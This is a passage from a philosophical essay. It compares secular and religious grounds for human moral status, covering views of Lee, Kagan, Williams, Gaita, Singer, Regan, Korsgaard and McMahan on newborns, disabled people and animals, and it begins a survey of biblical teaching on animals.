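Lee (2017), in *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject of Rights*, explains that someone can have a capacity she cannot yet use, such as a student who can run a marathon if she first trains for eight or ten weeks. He also imagines being in a coma that has destroyed all his memories and skills, so that when he wakes up he will have to learn to walk and talk again. Killing him would be wrong, although he cannot think now and nothing of his earlier mental life remains. Lee infers that his rational nature is enough to give him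 a right to life. But because he will recover, the example gives more support to protecting a newborn, who also has a future as a rational being, than to the claim that a rational nature gives worth to someone who will never reason.

Lee and George also argue from fairness:

1. People recognise that goods such as health, knowledge and friendship are worth pursuing in other people's lives as well as their own.
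2. In pursuing these goods, they demand that other rational agents respect their efforts.
3. To be consistent, they must respect the good of every being that directs its own life by reason, or has the potential to do so.

The first two steps support mutual respect among people who can make and understand such demands. The third adds beings that have only the potential to do so. Consistency alone does not obviously require including someone who will never realise that potential, since we do not demand respect from her any more than we do from a pig.

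Wolterstorff objects to this view that he would not treasure a wrecked car for its excellent design. He admits that others may disagree, and that they would then have a secular account they found adequate. Lee and George can reply that a person is not valuable as a means of producing something else. They argue that if children mattered only for their valuable qualities, it would be acceptable to kill one child to have two. This is a good reason to value individuals themselves, but it does not show that only individuals with a rational nature have such value, since someone could hold that a pig also matters for its own sake.

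Jeff McMahan and the philosopher Don Marquis object that some human beings, such as anencephalic infants, who are born without much of their brain, lack even a basic capacity for reason. Lee replies that these infants have the capacity but something blocks it, and that surgeons may one day learn to correct the problem. He does not argue that the infants have rights because they belong to a kind whose typical members can reason, since he thinks each individual must have the property that gives it rights. He adds that anything wholly without the capacity would not be human. That protects the claim that every human being has a rational nature, but only by allowing that a living child of human parents might not be human.

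### Smith's non-religious case

Wesley J. Smith of the Discovery Institute, an American think tank, believes that God made human beings in his image but does not rely on this in public argument. In First Things' *Human Exceptionalism and Equality Must Be Defended On All Fronts*, he notes that an opponent can simply answer, "So what? I don't believe in God." His alternative has four steps:

1. Human beings have unique capacities, such as moral agency, creativity and rationality.
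2. These capacities are morally important, not merely biological.
3. They justify human exceptionalism.
4. This opens the way to explaining why human beings alone have rights and duties.

Smith's best evidence concerns duties. In First Things' *More than "in God's Image"*, he observes that a sow that lets the runt of her litter starve is not a negligent parent, whereas a human mother would be monstrous if she did the same. A cat that plays with a fallen bird is not cruel in the way a human torturer is. Most adult humans are therefore answerable for their conduct in a way these animals are not. But a newborn is no more answerable than the cat, and Smith wants to show that every human life has equal value "simply and merely because it is human". He describes moral capacity as part of human nature, so he needs Lee and George's principle to extend his argument to newborns and people with profound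 impairments.

Smith also warns that if we think we are just another animal, we will behave like one, but this is a claim about what motivates us and doesn't provide grounds for special human worth.

### Having been able to become a person

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan suspects that most people do not really value species membership. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering* reports an example from one of his lectures: nobody thinks Superman matters less because he is not human. Kagan suggests that people instead value being a person, by which he means a self-conscious and at least minimally rational individual.

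Kagan proposes modal personism to cover humans who are not persons. As McMahan states the principle in *On 'Modal Personism'*, if two beings that are not persons have similar mental capacities, and only one of them could have been a person, that one has the higher moral status. An adult with dementia would still be a person without the disease. Someone with profound impairment could have been a person if her early development had gone normally. Chimpanzees and pigs, assuming they are not persons, could not have become persons given their genes. The visitors qualify because they are already persons.

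Kagan's official definition covers only individuals who can no longer become persons, so it excludes healthy newborns. McMahan points out that an anencephalic infant might then have higher status than a healthy one, which is impossible to believe. Kagan notes that he could include potential persons. But McMahan replies that if being closer to personhood raises status, a late foetus may count for more than a severely impaired adult with a similar mind.

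Genetic impairments cause another problem. Some philosophers think that nobody could have come into existence with very different genes. If that is right, a human born without the genes needed for a rational brain could never have been a person, and Kagan's intuition is that her status would be no higher than that of an animal with similar capacities. In *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, DeGrazia (2016) compares two infants who lack cerebral hemispheres, one because of a developmental accident and the other because of genes. It is hard to believe that the first has a higher moral status than the second.

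David DeGrazia's main objection is that what could have happened seems irrelevant to status. Fans may regret that their team's kicker missed a goal he could easily have scored, but the team still gets no points. Kagan hopes that a wider theory of "modal goods" will show why missed possibilities matter, and notes that we can reasonably feel more regret when a good outcome was close. DeGrazia accepts the point about regret but not the conclusion about status. DeGrazia has the better argument until someone provides the wider theory.

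McMahan and DeGrazia also imagine scientists changing a dog's brain until it becomes a person. If this were possible, ordinary dogs could have been persons too. McMahan considers the reply that a human infant's potential comes from within while the dog's depends on outside help, but he thinks this is only a difference of degree. Lee faces the same problem if he counts a future operation as evidence of an infant's blocked capacity. He can say that surgery would restore the infant's nature but replace the dog's. However, it is hard to see why adding the necessary genes to an infant who never had them would restore her nature.

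Singer replies in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that natural law philosophers already defend a similar view, on which members of a species count for more if its typical adults are persons. But at least one of them, Lee, rejects any appeal to typical members. Kagan's view is weaker than human exceptionalism, because he allows that an animal with a sufficiently more developed mind may matter more than a human who merely could have been a person.

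### Fellowship among human beings

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought it was a mistake to look for an impressive capacity that justifies caring about human beings. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* quote his principle that "humans as such have a claim on our attention and care" that other animals lack. The word "our" refers to human beings, so this is a claim they have on one another. Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams denied that human beings matter to the universe, but thought it enough that they matter more to us.

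Newborns, adults with dementia and people with profound impairments have this claim, whatever they can do. Chimpanzees and pigs do not, although Williams thought people also have reasons to extend their sympathy to animals. The visitors do not have it either, however intelligent they are. Williams thought that if they decided the universe would be better without us, we could resist out of loyalty to our species. We would not have to prove that we were better than them, just as a cultural group can resist assimilation without proving that its culture is the best.

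The American philosopher Cora Diamond likewise thinks that the idea of a human being has moral meaning before anyone compares capacities. In 1978 she observed that people do not eat their dead, even when someone has died in an accident and the meat would be good. In her view, this has nothing to do with the dead person's intelligence, because part of seeing someone as human is not seeing them as food. Christopher Grau notes that Diamond also thinks people undervalue animals, so she does not use this point to excuse cruelty.

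Critics compare loyalty to one's species with racism. Williams replied that racists usually either discriminate without giving a reason or invent one, such as a supposed difference in intelligence. He argued that people openly give "It's a human being" as a reason and feel no need to support it. The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could treat race as a basic reason in the same way. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that Williams admitted favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

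Williams also pointed out that oppressed people can eventually speak for themselves and demand equal treatment, while animals never will. But newborns and many people with profound impairments cannot speak for themselves either, and being unable to object does not make unequal treatment fair.

Williams's best reply to his critics is that human beings also value being human, so if rationality matters only because they value it, being human matters too. Savulescu answers that suffering is bad in itself. If so, we have a reason to prevent a pig's suffering whether or not humans value doing so. Williams doubted that there are values that do not depend on human attitudes. The University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, which quotes his description of the lecture, reports that he thought his critics were trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe". The dispute therefore depends partly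 on whether moral realism is true.

Even a moral realist can accept that people have some special duties to other human beings. Like a parent's duties to her own child, these do not show that outsiders have a lower moral status. If one of the visitors tortured a human being, loyalty to humanity would give other people a reason to intervene but would give the visitor no reason to stop. The victim must have some other claim against the visitor, and Williams's principle does not supply it. He gives a secular defence of favouring human beings, but he does not account for the human worth that Wolterstorff wanted philosophers to explain.

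### Love that reveals worth

The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita worked in a psychiatric hospital as a student in the 1960s. *Raimond Gaita's Nun and Unconditional Love* (Cordner, 2025) discusses his account of patients whom doctors judged incurable and whose families had long stopped visiting. Staff often treated them brutally. A few devoted psychiatrists spoke of the patients' inalienable dignity, and Gaita sincerely agreed. Then the way a nun talked to the patients made him realise that he and even the best psychiatrists had been condescending, and that they had not really believed what they said about equality.

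On Gaita's principle, every human being has a worth that does not depend on abilities or achievements and that love like the nun's can reveal. The principle covers all three human cases but does not clearly exclude the others, because someone might love a chimpanzee, a pig or one of the visitors in a way that seemed just as revealing. To support human exceptionalism, Gaita would need a reason to think that people who love animals in this way misjudge them, or that the worth such love reveals in animals is lower.

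An obvious objection is that love is weak evidence of special worth, because people can love things that lack it, as Wolterstorff's example of Nathan and his stuffed animal shows. Gaita would answer that he did not infer the patients' worth from the nun's love for them. Her behaviour showed him what was wrong with his own, much as seeing a brave act can make someone aware of his cowardice. His experience is therefore some evidence of the patients' worth, at least for him, but another observer might have seen only kindness.

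Christopher Cordner argues that the encounter changed how Gaita understood everyone's value, including his own, because Gaita saw that this value had never depended on the abilities the patients had lost. Cordner thinks talk of equality obscures this by suggesting that Gaita already knew what made people like himself valuable and then discovered that the patients met the same standard.

Gaita also appeals to the love saints have shown for terrible criminals. Without it, he says, a mother's love for her criminal child would seem understandable but limited. The article *Defending Gaita's Example of Saintly Behaviour* answers critics who say that the nun did nothing spectacular, or that the example works only for someone who already has certain beliefs. But it concedes that by claiming that saints love impartially, Gaita leaves himself open to the charge that there is something oppressive about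 saintly behaviour.

The nun may well have thought that God loved the patients. An atheist can say that her faith explains why she loved them, but not what made them worthy of love. This is coherent, but Gaita still has not explained why the patients have worth, which was part of Wolterstorff's challenge. Gaita would probably think it a mistake to look for an explanation in some further property.

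### The five grounds compared

The table shows whether each individual would have the special worth or claim that each principle describes. The first column applies Kant's principle to individuals. Kateb's claim about the stature of the species would cover the three human cases if every member of the species shares in that stature.

| Case | Can reason or act morally now | Has a rational nature | Is or could have been a person | Is a fellow human being | Love can reveal worth |
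|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newborn | No | Yes | Only if potential persons count | Yes | Yes |
| An adult with advanced dementia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person born with profound cognitive impairment | No | Yes, if the capacity is blocked and not absent | Yes, unless the cause is genetic | Yes | Yes |
| A chimpanzee | To some extent | No | No, unless enhancement counts | No | Perhaps |
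| A pig | No | No | No, unless enhancement counts | No | Perhaps |
| An intelligent visitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps |

Only fellowship clearly includes all three human beings and excludes both animals, but it does so by defining the claim as one that humans have on other humans. Rational nature comes closest to the worth Wolterstorff describes. It succeeds only if an unusable capacity is a real feature of an individual and matters enough to outweigh the chimpanzee's actual abilities. Many people will find this account more natural than Kagan's appeal to what might have been, but Lee and George have not shown that rejecting it is a mistake.

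### Why equal worth?

A theory could place every human being above every animal and still rank some people above others. *Back to basics* (Sagar, 2017) cites Ronald Dworkin's observation that all serious approaches in contemporary political theory accept that people have equal worth, but this agreement does not explain why they do. If reason makes humans more valuable than pigs, one may ask why people who reason better are not more valuable still. Lee and George quote the philosopher Richard Arneson, who notes that a creative genius has richer interests than an ordinary person, just as a human has richer interests than a baboon.

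The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron takes this problem seriously and devotes a chapter to Hastings Rashdall, an English clergyman and philosopher of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Rashdall argued that anyone who ranks humans above animals because of their capacities must accept that capacities matter among humans too, and he drew racist conclusions from this. His beliefs about race were false, but correcting them does not answer his argument, because individuals still differ in ability.

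John Rawls answered in 1971 that equality depends on a range property, which people have equally if they fall anywhere within a certain range. A point near the edge of a circle, for example, is as much inside it as the centre is. Waldron gives the example of being in Scotland, which is as true of Gretna Green, near the border, as it is of Edinburgh. Rawls thought that people are entitled to equal justice if they have at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and a conception of their own good.

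This shows that equality is compatible with differences in ability, but not that the differences are unimportant. The distance of a place in Scotland from the border doesn't affect whether Scots law applies there, though it matters to someone driving to England. A defender of range properties therefore has to explain why worth is like being subject to a law and not like a driving distance.

Wolterstorff does not think differences in worth matter for human rights, because each person needs only enough worth to have those rights. Having that much worth may be enough for a right not to be tortured, but equality requires more. If a doctor could save only one of two patients, a small difference in worth might justify choosing the more intelligent one.

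Lee and George reply that a rational nature does not come in degrees. Some animals run faster than others, but all are equally mortal, and in the same way everyone with a rational nature is equally a person. This reply works if worth depends only on having that nature. Rashdall could still ask why worth depends on the nature rather than on the reasoning it makes possible, since that reasoning is what makes the nature impressive, and it varies from person to person.

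Waldron argues in *One Another's Equals* that no single characteristic is the basis of equality. He suggests that several range properties work together, since people have moral and personal lives to lead and can use reason in leading them (quoted in Standpoint, 2017). James Mumford, who reviewed the book for Standpoint, doubts that capacities which are inadequate separately become adequate when combined, and notes that some people with profound intellectual disabilities may have none of them.

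According to Shand's review of *One Another's Equals*, Waldron answers that a newborn's potential has not yet developed and a profoundly disabled person's has been tragically compromised, while neither is true of a chimpanzee. Waldron accepts that people can still ask whether this difference is morally significant, which is much the same question that Lee's and Kagan's answers face.

Waldron, who is a Christian, also considers whether religion can support human equality in a way that secular theories cannot. He does not think quoting scripture settles the matter, but he warns that nobody knows how much of our belief in equality would survive if we removed every religious idea from it. His earlier work discusses one such idea from the English philosopher John Locke, who thought that anyone able to form abstract ideas could work out that God exists and that they must obey him. On Waldron's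 reading, this explains why reaching that threshold matters but differences above it do not. A professor and a farm labourer are both God's servants, and the professor's greater intelligence does not make him less answerable to God.

A secular philosopher could similarly argue that everyone who understands moral claims is equally bound by them. That would explain why clever people are not exempt from moral rules, but it is less clear why it would make everyone's life equally valuable. Locke had the additional premise that people belong to God and so may not use one another as if some were made for others' benefit.

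His argument still does not cover people who will never form an abstract idea. Waldron discusses them separately in a chapter called *The Profoundly Disabled as Our Human Equals*, and believers who want to include them have to appeal to something else, such as God's love for them. Belief in God also does not automatically lead to equality. In the late nineteenth century, Pope Leo XIII taught that God had appointed different orders in society, unequal in dignity, rights and power. Believers therefore also have to argue about which differences between people matter to God.

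## Secular views that give animals moral status of their own

Some secular philosophers think that humans have no special worth. They still believe in real moral duties, and they argue that people owe some of them directly to animals.

### Kant's indirect duties

Kant denied that people owe animals anything. He divided the world into persons, who are rational and must be treated as ends in themselves, and things, which have value only as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that being able to think "I" raises a human being "infinitely above all the other beings on earth". He thought animals could not think "I", so he counted them as things.

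Kant still condemned cruelty. Levine, in *Korsgaard on animals and ethics*, quotes Kant's example of a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Kant thought the man violates no duty to the dog but damages his own humanity, because anyone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". He concluded that our duties towards animals are "merely indirect duties towards humanity" (quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Fellow Creatures*). Thomas Aquinas had given a similar reason for avoiding cruelty.

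Tom Regan, in *The Case for Animal Rights* (The Animals Voice), asks readers to imagine that a neighbour kicks their dog. On an indirect view, the neighbour has wronged the owner but not the dog, which is hard to believe. Camenzind (2021) reports that Kant's modern defenders stress how much practical protection his position can give animals. But even generous protection could rest on the wrong reason. Suppose a man beats his dog after a bad day at work and is gentler with his children as a result. If cruelty to animals were wrong only because it leads to cruelty to people, this beating would not be wrong.

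Kant could reply that the man still fails in a duty to himself. In *Précis of fellow creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) distinguishes this claim from the claim that cruelty to animals makes people cruel to one another, which she argues is incoherent. If beating a dog makes people callous when beating a carpet does not, that is because a dog can suffer cruelty much as a human being can, and then the objections to cruelty to human beings apply to the dog as well.

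### Singer's equal consideration of interests

Peter Singer starts from interests instead of reason. He follows Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, which holds that people should do whatever has the best consequences for everyone's well-being. Bentham said that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Singer argues that people should give equal weight to similar interests, whoever has them. He uses the word "speciesism" for giving an interest less weight because of its owner's species. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in a 1970 pamphlet against animal experiments, and Singer made it widely known in *Animal Liberation* (1975).

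In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer says that concern for children growing up in America requires teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may require no more than food, space and the company of other pigs. Giving a child and a pig equal consideration therefore means treating them very differently. But if both break a leg, and their pain is equally bad and has no further effects, Singer thinks there is just as much reason to relieve the pig's pain as the child's.

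Their lives need not have equal value either. Maya looks forward to her birthday and wants to become a vet, and her death would frustrate those hopes. Singer thinks it is generally worse to kill a being that has desires about its own future than one with no sense of existing over time. In an FAQ from his Princeton website, reposted by Progress Pond, he says he would almost always save a human from a fire before a mouse.

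Singer also has an answer to Hastings Rashdall, who thought that anyone who ranks humans above animals for their abilities must also rank humans by ability. Singer regards equality as a rule about how to treat people, not a fact about their abilities. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that although Isaac Newton understood more than others, "he was not therefore lord of the property or persons of others". Singer argues that if greater intelligence does not entitle one human to exploit another, it does not entitle humans to exploit animals either.

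Singer's argument works against people who think that cleverness, or simply being human, makes a being's pain matter more. It works less well against Patrick Lee and Robert George, who give special worth to everyone with a rational nature, including intelligent beings from other planets. They do not favour a species as such, so Singer has to show that a rational nature does not have the importance they give it.

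Another objection is that nobody can measure a pig's suffering against a person's. Singer admits that such comparisons are imprecise but thinks precision is often unnecessary. He argues that people would have to radically change their diets, farms, laboratories and zoos even if they spared animals only when humans quite certainly had far less at stake.

### Regan's subjects of a life

Utilitarians weigh everyone's interests together, so they may have to accept harming a few individuals for a larger benefit to others. The Christian Century gives the example of killing ten infants in research that would cure cancer, and comments that people with religious ethics find this monstrous. Regan rejects such sacrifices on secular grounds. He compares the utilitarian view of individuals to caring about the liquid in a cup but not the cup. He holds that individuals themselves have value and have rights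 that people may not override merely to produce a better total.

Regan is concerned with individuals who are subjects of a life. They have beliefs, desires, memories and feelings, remain the same individuals over time, and have lives that can go well or badly for them regardless of their usefulness to others. *Introduction to Part One*, a survey of arguments about animal rights, describes this as expanding Kant's focus on rational beings. Regan holds that all subjects of a life have equal inherent value. He rejects the idea that animals have less because they reason less, since some humans would then have less too.

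Regan holds that a human being and a dog have equal value, but he would still save the human being if only one could live. He imagines an overloaded lifeboat carrying four human beings and a dog, one of whom must be thrown overboard, and says it should be the dog, because the dog would lose less by dying. Maya and the pig could therefore have the same right not to be killed for someone else's benefit, even though Maya would lose more by dying.

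Carl Cohen, a critic of animal rights, grants that animals have simple desires and interests but denies that having interests is relevant to having rights. He then needs another basis for the rights of humans who cannot reason, which is the problem of species overlap again. Regan also has difficulty with newborns. He is confident that normal mammals over a year old are subjects of a life, but he gives younger infants the benefit of the doubt. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, objects that any such line is arbitrary, because a tiny mental difference would make an enormous difference to moral status. Regan says only that being a subject of a life is enough for inherent value, so beings below the line may have it too, but he does not explain what would give it to them.

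### Korsgaard's fellow creatures

Kant imagined the first man who told a sheep that nature had given it its fleece for his use. Hettinger, in *Fellow Creatures*, quotes Kant's comment that the man "no longer regarded them as fellow creatures", meaning the animals. Christine Korsgaard took the phrase as the title of her 2018 book, in which she uses Kant's own theory to argue that animals are ends in themselves:

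1. People who act for reasons must think of themselves as ends in themselves.
2. Part of this is thinking of themselves as able to make moral laws through their choices. Another part is thinking of their own good as absolutely valuable and worth pursuing.
3. They think of their own good in this way simply because they are creatures for whom things can be good or bad.
4. Things can be good or bad for other animals too.
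5. So people must treat the good of animals as absolutely valuable.

As Sebo (2019) puts her conclusion, anyone who values anything at all must value all sentient beings as ends.

Kant thought that rational beings make moral laws for themselves and one another, which a pig cannot do. Korsgaard replies that a law can protect those who had no part in making it. A city council's laws, for example, protect babies, who cannot vote.

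A Kantian is more likely to resist the third step and say that people value their own good because it is the good of a rational being. But someone with toothache does not usually think her pain matters because she can reason. If her pain gives her a claim to help just because it is bad for her, a pig in pain seems to have a similar claim. The argument has the same gap as Korsgaard's theory of obligation, since a person who must value her own good may deny that she must value anyone else's. But if the gap is fatal, it also removes the duty to other human beings, so someone who wants to keep that duty cannot use the gap to exclude animals.

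Korsgaard also argues that it makes no sense to call people simply more important than animals, because whatever is good or important must be good for or important to someone. Maya matters more to her parents than the pig does, and the pig's life matters most to the pig, but there is no neutral point of view from which to rank the two. Pigs cannot act morally as humans can, but she thinks it is a mistake to rate them lower by a standard that does not apply to them. She also denies that a pig's life is worse for lacking music it could never enjoy.

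A believer may answer that God has a point of view from which to rank humans and animals, and that Jesus told his followers they were worth more than many sparrows. Korsgaard could accept that human beings are more important to God. Peter Levine remarks that a God with wants would be in the same position as the rest of us. The believer also has to claim that God's preference settles how important everyone is, not just how important they are to God.

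Without a ranking, Korsgaard has a harder time than Singer or Regan explaining why a stranger should save Maya before the pig. She also denies that we can add up the goods of different creatures, so she cannot decide by counting lives or pleasures. But she is clear about most of what people do to animals. She thinks people should not eat them, even from humane farms, and in Harvard Medical School's *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* she says we have no right to perform painful or fatal experiments on them.

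### Is the sanctity of human life a Christian remnant?

Singer thinks many people still believe in the sanctity of human life even though they have given up the Christian doctrines that produced this belief. In *Practical Ethics* he points out that the Greeks and Romans allowed people to kill deformed infants, and that Plato and Aristotle approved. Christians taught instead that everyone born of human parents has an immortal soul, and that killing a human being usurps God's right to decide when that person dies. According to Times Higher Education's *Heartless animal or rational beast?*, Singer argues that it is time to abandon the belief as well as the doctrines. Mohler, in *Is the Sanctity of Human Life an Outmoded Concept?*, quotes a 1983 commentary in which Singer wrote that the belief was "under attack" and that the growing acceptance of abortion had been the first major blow.

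Even if this history is right, the origin of the belief does not settle whether it is true, just as the origin of the idea of human rights does not settle whether people have them. The origin matters when nothing else supports the belief. An atheist may be certain that all human lives are equally sacred but have no reason to give except that it seems obvious. She should worry if it seems obvious only because her ancestors believed in immortal souls.

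Singer's argument is therefore a challenge to find other support, and it applies to some of his own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002) traces the Western belief in people's equal worth partly to the Christian idea that God loves all human beings. If Christian origins discredited a belief, they would count against human equality, which Singer extends to animals. He can answer that equal consideration has independent support, because from an impartial point of view nobody's pain matters more just because of whose it is. Defenders of newborns can also look for support that doesn't depend on Christianity.

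Singer gives a second explanation in a passage from *Practical Ethics* reproduced in Skeptic Ink's *Freethought #Fridayreads* (2014), where he says that there are no doubt good evolutionary reasons why people instinctively feel protective towards infants. If so, the attitude does not come only from Christianity, although Christianity may have extended it to infants whom the Romans abandoned. Evolution also explains why people care about pain, yet Singer does not conclude that pain is unimportant, so he needs a reason for trusting our concern about pain but not our protectiveness towards infants.

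Many Christians would accept much of Singer's history but draw the opposite lesson. If people protected weak and disabled infants because they believed God valued them, losing that protection is a reason to take the belief more seriously.

### Newborns and people with profound impairments

Religious critics argue that Singer's view lowers some human beings while raising animals. Christian Research Institute's *Death with a Happy Face* objects that by his definition dogs, cats and dolphins are persons, while newborns and some people with Alzheimer's disease are not. In Religion & Liberty Online's *‘Worth More than Many Sparrows’*, the Protestant theologian Jordan Ballor cites Singer's assurance that he wants to raise animals up, not "to lower the status of any humans". Ballor agrees that animals have some value of their own but says that only the image of God explains why human beings have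 more. He adds that reason cannot explain this, because angels presumably reason better than people, yet God seems to value people more.

The critics' argument is most persuasive when it starts from a moral judgement that many atheists share. Killing a newborn, or an adult with profound cognitive impairment, seems to wrong the victim as gravely as killing anyone else. If worth depended on self-awareness, killing them would wrong them less. So worth seems to depend on something Singer has left out.

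Singer accepts that killing a newborn wrongs it less than killing a person wrongs that person. By a person he means a being that can anticipate the future and have desires about it. He still says that killing a newborn is almost always terrible, mainly because its parents usually love it. Even if they don't want a healthy baby, he thinks killing it would be wrong because many other couples would want it. When someone with dementia has lost all sense of the future, Singer thinks we should be guided by what they would have wanted.

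Some critics misreport Singer. First Things' *Disingenuous Peter Singer Tries to Wiggle Out of Infanticide Scorn* accuses him of equating a baby's life with a mackerel's, but in the sentence it quotes, he claims only that killing either is less wrong than killing a person. His actual position on disabled infants is still controversial. Doctors already let some severely disabled newborns die by withholding treatment. Singer argues that if parents and doctors decide it is better for a baby to die, they should be able to end its life quickly instead of leaving it to die of dehydration or infection. BioEdge's *Peter Singer* quotes him as saying that such decisions belong to parents and "never the state". Baranová (2025), in *Infanticide in bioethics*, lists conditions that Singer and Helga Kuhse proposed in 1985, including written consent from the parents and certification by two experienced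 doctors. Singer and Kuhse also held that killing a disabled infant is unjustified if someone else is willing to adopt it.

Singer extends his argument beyond lives of misery. In *4.1 Singer on abortion, disability and replaceability* (2012), an extract from *Practical Ethics*, he considers the view that infants are replaceable, so that parents might end the life of a baby with haemophilia and have a healthier child instead. He says this is less bizarre than it first appears, because society already treats some disabled members of our species as replaceable when parents test for a disability in pregnancy, have an abortion and try again. A reader could equally infer that something is wrong with those abortions, or that birth matters more than Singer allows.

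Most of Singer's reasons for protecting a healthy newborn also concern other people. If nobody loved or wanted the baby, those reasons would disappear, leaving only the lesser wrong to the baby itself. Many people object that parents are right to love their baby because the baby already matters, and this objection does not depend on religion. Regan would give the baby the benefit of the doubt. Korsgaard argues that the baby definitely has moral standing, because an infant is a human being at an early stage of life, not a separate kind of being, and moral standing belongs to the subject of the whole life. So the religious critics have found a serious problem for Singer, but not for every secular view that includes animals.

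### Disability and relationships

Philosophers of disability raise different objections. Baranová reports that Adrienne Asch and Eva Kittay both think Singer's judgements about the quality of disabled people's lives reflect prejudice. Asch holds that other people's attitudes, not disability itself, make disabled people's lives worse, and Kittay that discrimination and other barriers matter far more than impairments. People also underestimate what disabled people can do. In Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), a father describes years of conversations with his son Jamie, who has Down syndrome, about the film *Babe* and whether it is right to eat animals. These objections are strong when parents have to decide about an actual baby, but less relevant to someone who will never have much self-awareness under any social conditions, if there are such people.

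Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has profound cognitive impairments, also rejects the assumption that moral status depends only on what goes on inside an individual's mind. She thinks relationships matter too, and that every human being is some mother's child, even after their family has died. But a piglet is a sow's offspring, so Kittay needs to explain why human relationships create a higher status. If her answer is that they are relationships among fellow human beings, her view has much the same difficulty as Bernard Williams's loyalty to humanity, which gives outsiders no reason to respect us.

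Comparing people to animals can also be dangerous. Crary describes how people in Europe and the English-speaking world have used comparisons between cognitive disability and animality to urge the abuse and killing of disabled people. Philosophers therefore have good reason to take care over how they make the comparison and who hears it, though misuse would not make a true claim about moral status false.

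Jeff McMahan takes the danger seriously. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (McMahan, 2009), he recalls being asked whether his work on cognitively impaired people could achieve anything but an "ethics of exclusion". He answers that the philosophers who first compared such people with animals assumed that nobody may sacrifice these people for others' benefit, and used this assumption to criticise the treatment of animals. Most people think a surgeon may kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save one human being, but nobody suggests killing a human being with lower mental capacities than the chimpanzee, even to save several others. McMahan thinks no one has yet shown how both beliefs can be right.

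### McMahan's doubts about human equality

McMahan (2008) distinguishes two problems in *Challenges to Human Equality*. The separation problem, which species overlap creates, is to find a morally important difference between all human beings and all animals. He believes it has no solution. The equality problem, which Rashdall raised, is to explain how people whose capacities differ can be moral equals.

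McMahan had tried to solve it with a threshold of mental capacity. Below it, the wrongness of killing depends on how strong an interest the victim has in continuing to live. That interest is weaker when the victim has little psychological connection with its future self, as with a newborn. Above the threshold, everyone has equal worth, and all wrongful killings are equally wrong if the victims are innocent and the killers acted in similar ways.

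He now thinks several objections to this are powerful. Children's minds develop gradually, so it is implausible that each child suddenly becomes everyone else's equal. A threshold low enough to include very young children would probably also include chimpanzees. It is also odd to ignore how much a victim loses. Breaking someone's leg is worse than breaking a toe because it does more harm, and a twenty-year-old usually loses far more by dying than a ninety-year-old does. But most people do not think murdering the ninety-year-old is less wrong.

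McMahan considers adding a middle tier for young children, many profoundly impaired people and some animals, whose protection would increase with their mental capacities. This would make the change in protection as children grow up less abrupt, because a child just below the upper line would already have almost as much protection as an adult. But if that line matters, it seems that people may never sacrifice someone barely above it to save others just below it, however many there are. It is implausible that such a small mental difference could rule this out. Removing the lines altogether would give people with greater mental capacities greater protection throughout life. McMahan calls such a view "profoundly counterintuitive" and warns that people would abuse it even if it were true. He cannot bring himself to abandon human equality, but concludes that it seems to rest on "distressingly insecure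 foundations".

McMahan's admission supports the religious critics' claim that secular defences of equality are incomplete, but it does not show that a religious defence succeeds. God's equal love would avoid the problem of degrees only if being loved by God gives people their worth and God does not love pigs in the same way.

### Which judgement to give up

Given species overlap, three common beliefs cannot all be true:

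1. All human beings have equal moral status.
2. People may sacrifice chimpanzees and pigs for purposes that would never justify sacrificing a human being.
3. Moral status depends on an individual's own mental capacities.

Singer keeps the third belief and gives up the other two. In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), he proposes replacing the equal value of human life with a graduated view that applies to humans and animals alike. Regan and Korsgaard give up the second belief and try to keep human equality. Kittay gives up the third belief and appeals to relationships. Most of the religious critics also give up the third, but they appeal to God and usually keep the second.

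They also disagree about how much a firm conviction should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of painful, dangerous experiments on a human being who cannot consent and will not benefit. Kittay thinks no argument should shake our conviction that these are terribly wrong. McMahan thinks even a conviction this firm needs scrutiny, especially if it conflicts with other deeply held convictions. Singer gives such convictions no authority of their own. *Discoursive humanity as a transcendental basis for cognitive disability ethics and policies* argues that Kittay's and McMahan's conclusions rest less on their theories than on their prior convictions about who must count as an equal.

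Singer's position is hard to hold consistently, because he also relies on a belief that people accept without proof, that pain is bad. But Kittay's conviction does not establish as much as a defender of human exceptionalism needs. It is about what nobody may do to a human being, and someone can be completely certain of it while thinking that the same experiment on a chimpanzee is also terribly wrong. Of the three beliefs, the second is the easiest to doubt, since people benefit from it and the animals cannot object. McMahan thinks that consistency and moral caution should lead those who campaign for the rights of people with severe cognitive impairments to accept "the inconveniences of being vegetarian".

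## What Jewish, Christian and Muslim teaching says about using animals

Jews, Christians and Muslims agree that God created the animals, but they disagree about how people may treat them. Some infer that God made animals for human use, while others infer that animals belong to God and people may use them only on his terms. Both sides appeal to the same scriptures, and for Jews and Christians much depends on how a few passages fit together.

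### From plants to meat

In Genesis 1:28, God tells the first human beings to subdue the earth and rule over every living thing that moves on it. The Hebrew verb for "rule", *radah*, leaves open how gently they should rule. Leviticus 25:43 uses the same verb to forbid ruling harshly over Israelite servants, which would make little sense if ruling were always harsh. In Ezekiel 34, God condemns Israel's leaders as shepherds who ruled their flock by force and did not bind up the injured. The verb for "subdue" is more violent, but in Genesis it applies to the earth, not the animals.

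The next two verses limit this rule. God gives people seed-bearing plants and fruit to eat, and gives animals green plants. Dominion therefore did not at first include killing animals for food, and anyone who uses Genesis to justify eating meat needs a later passage.

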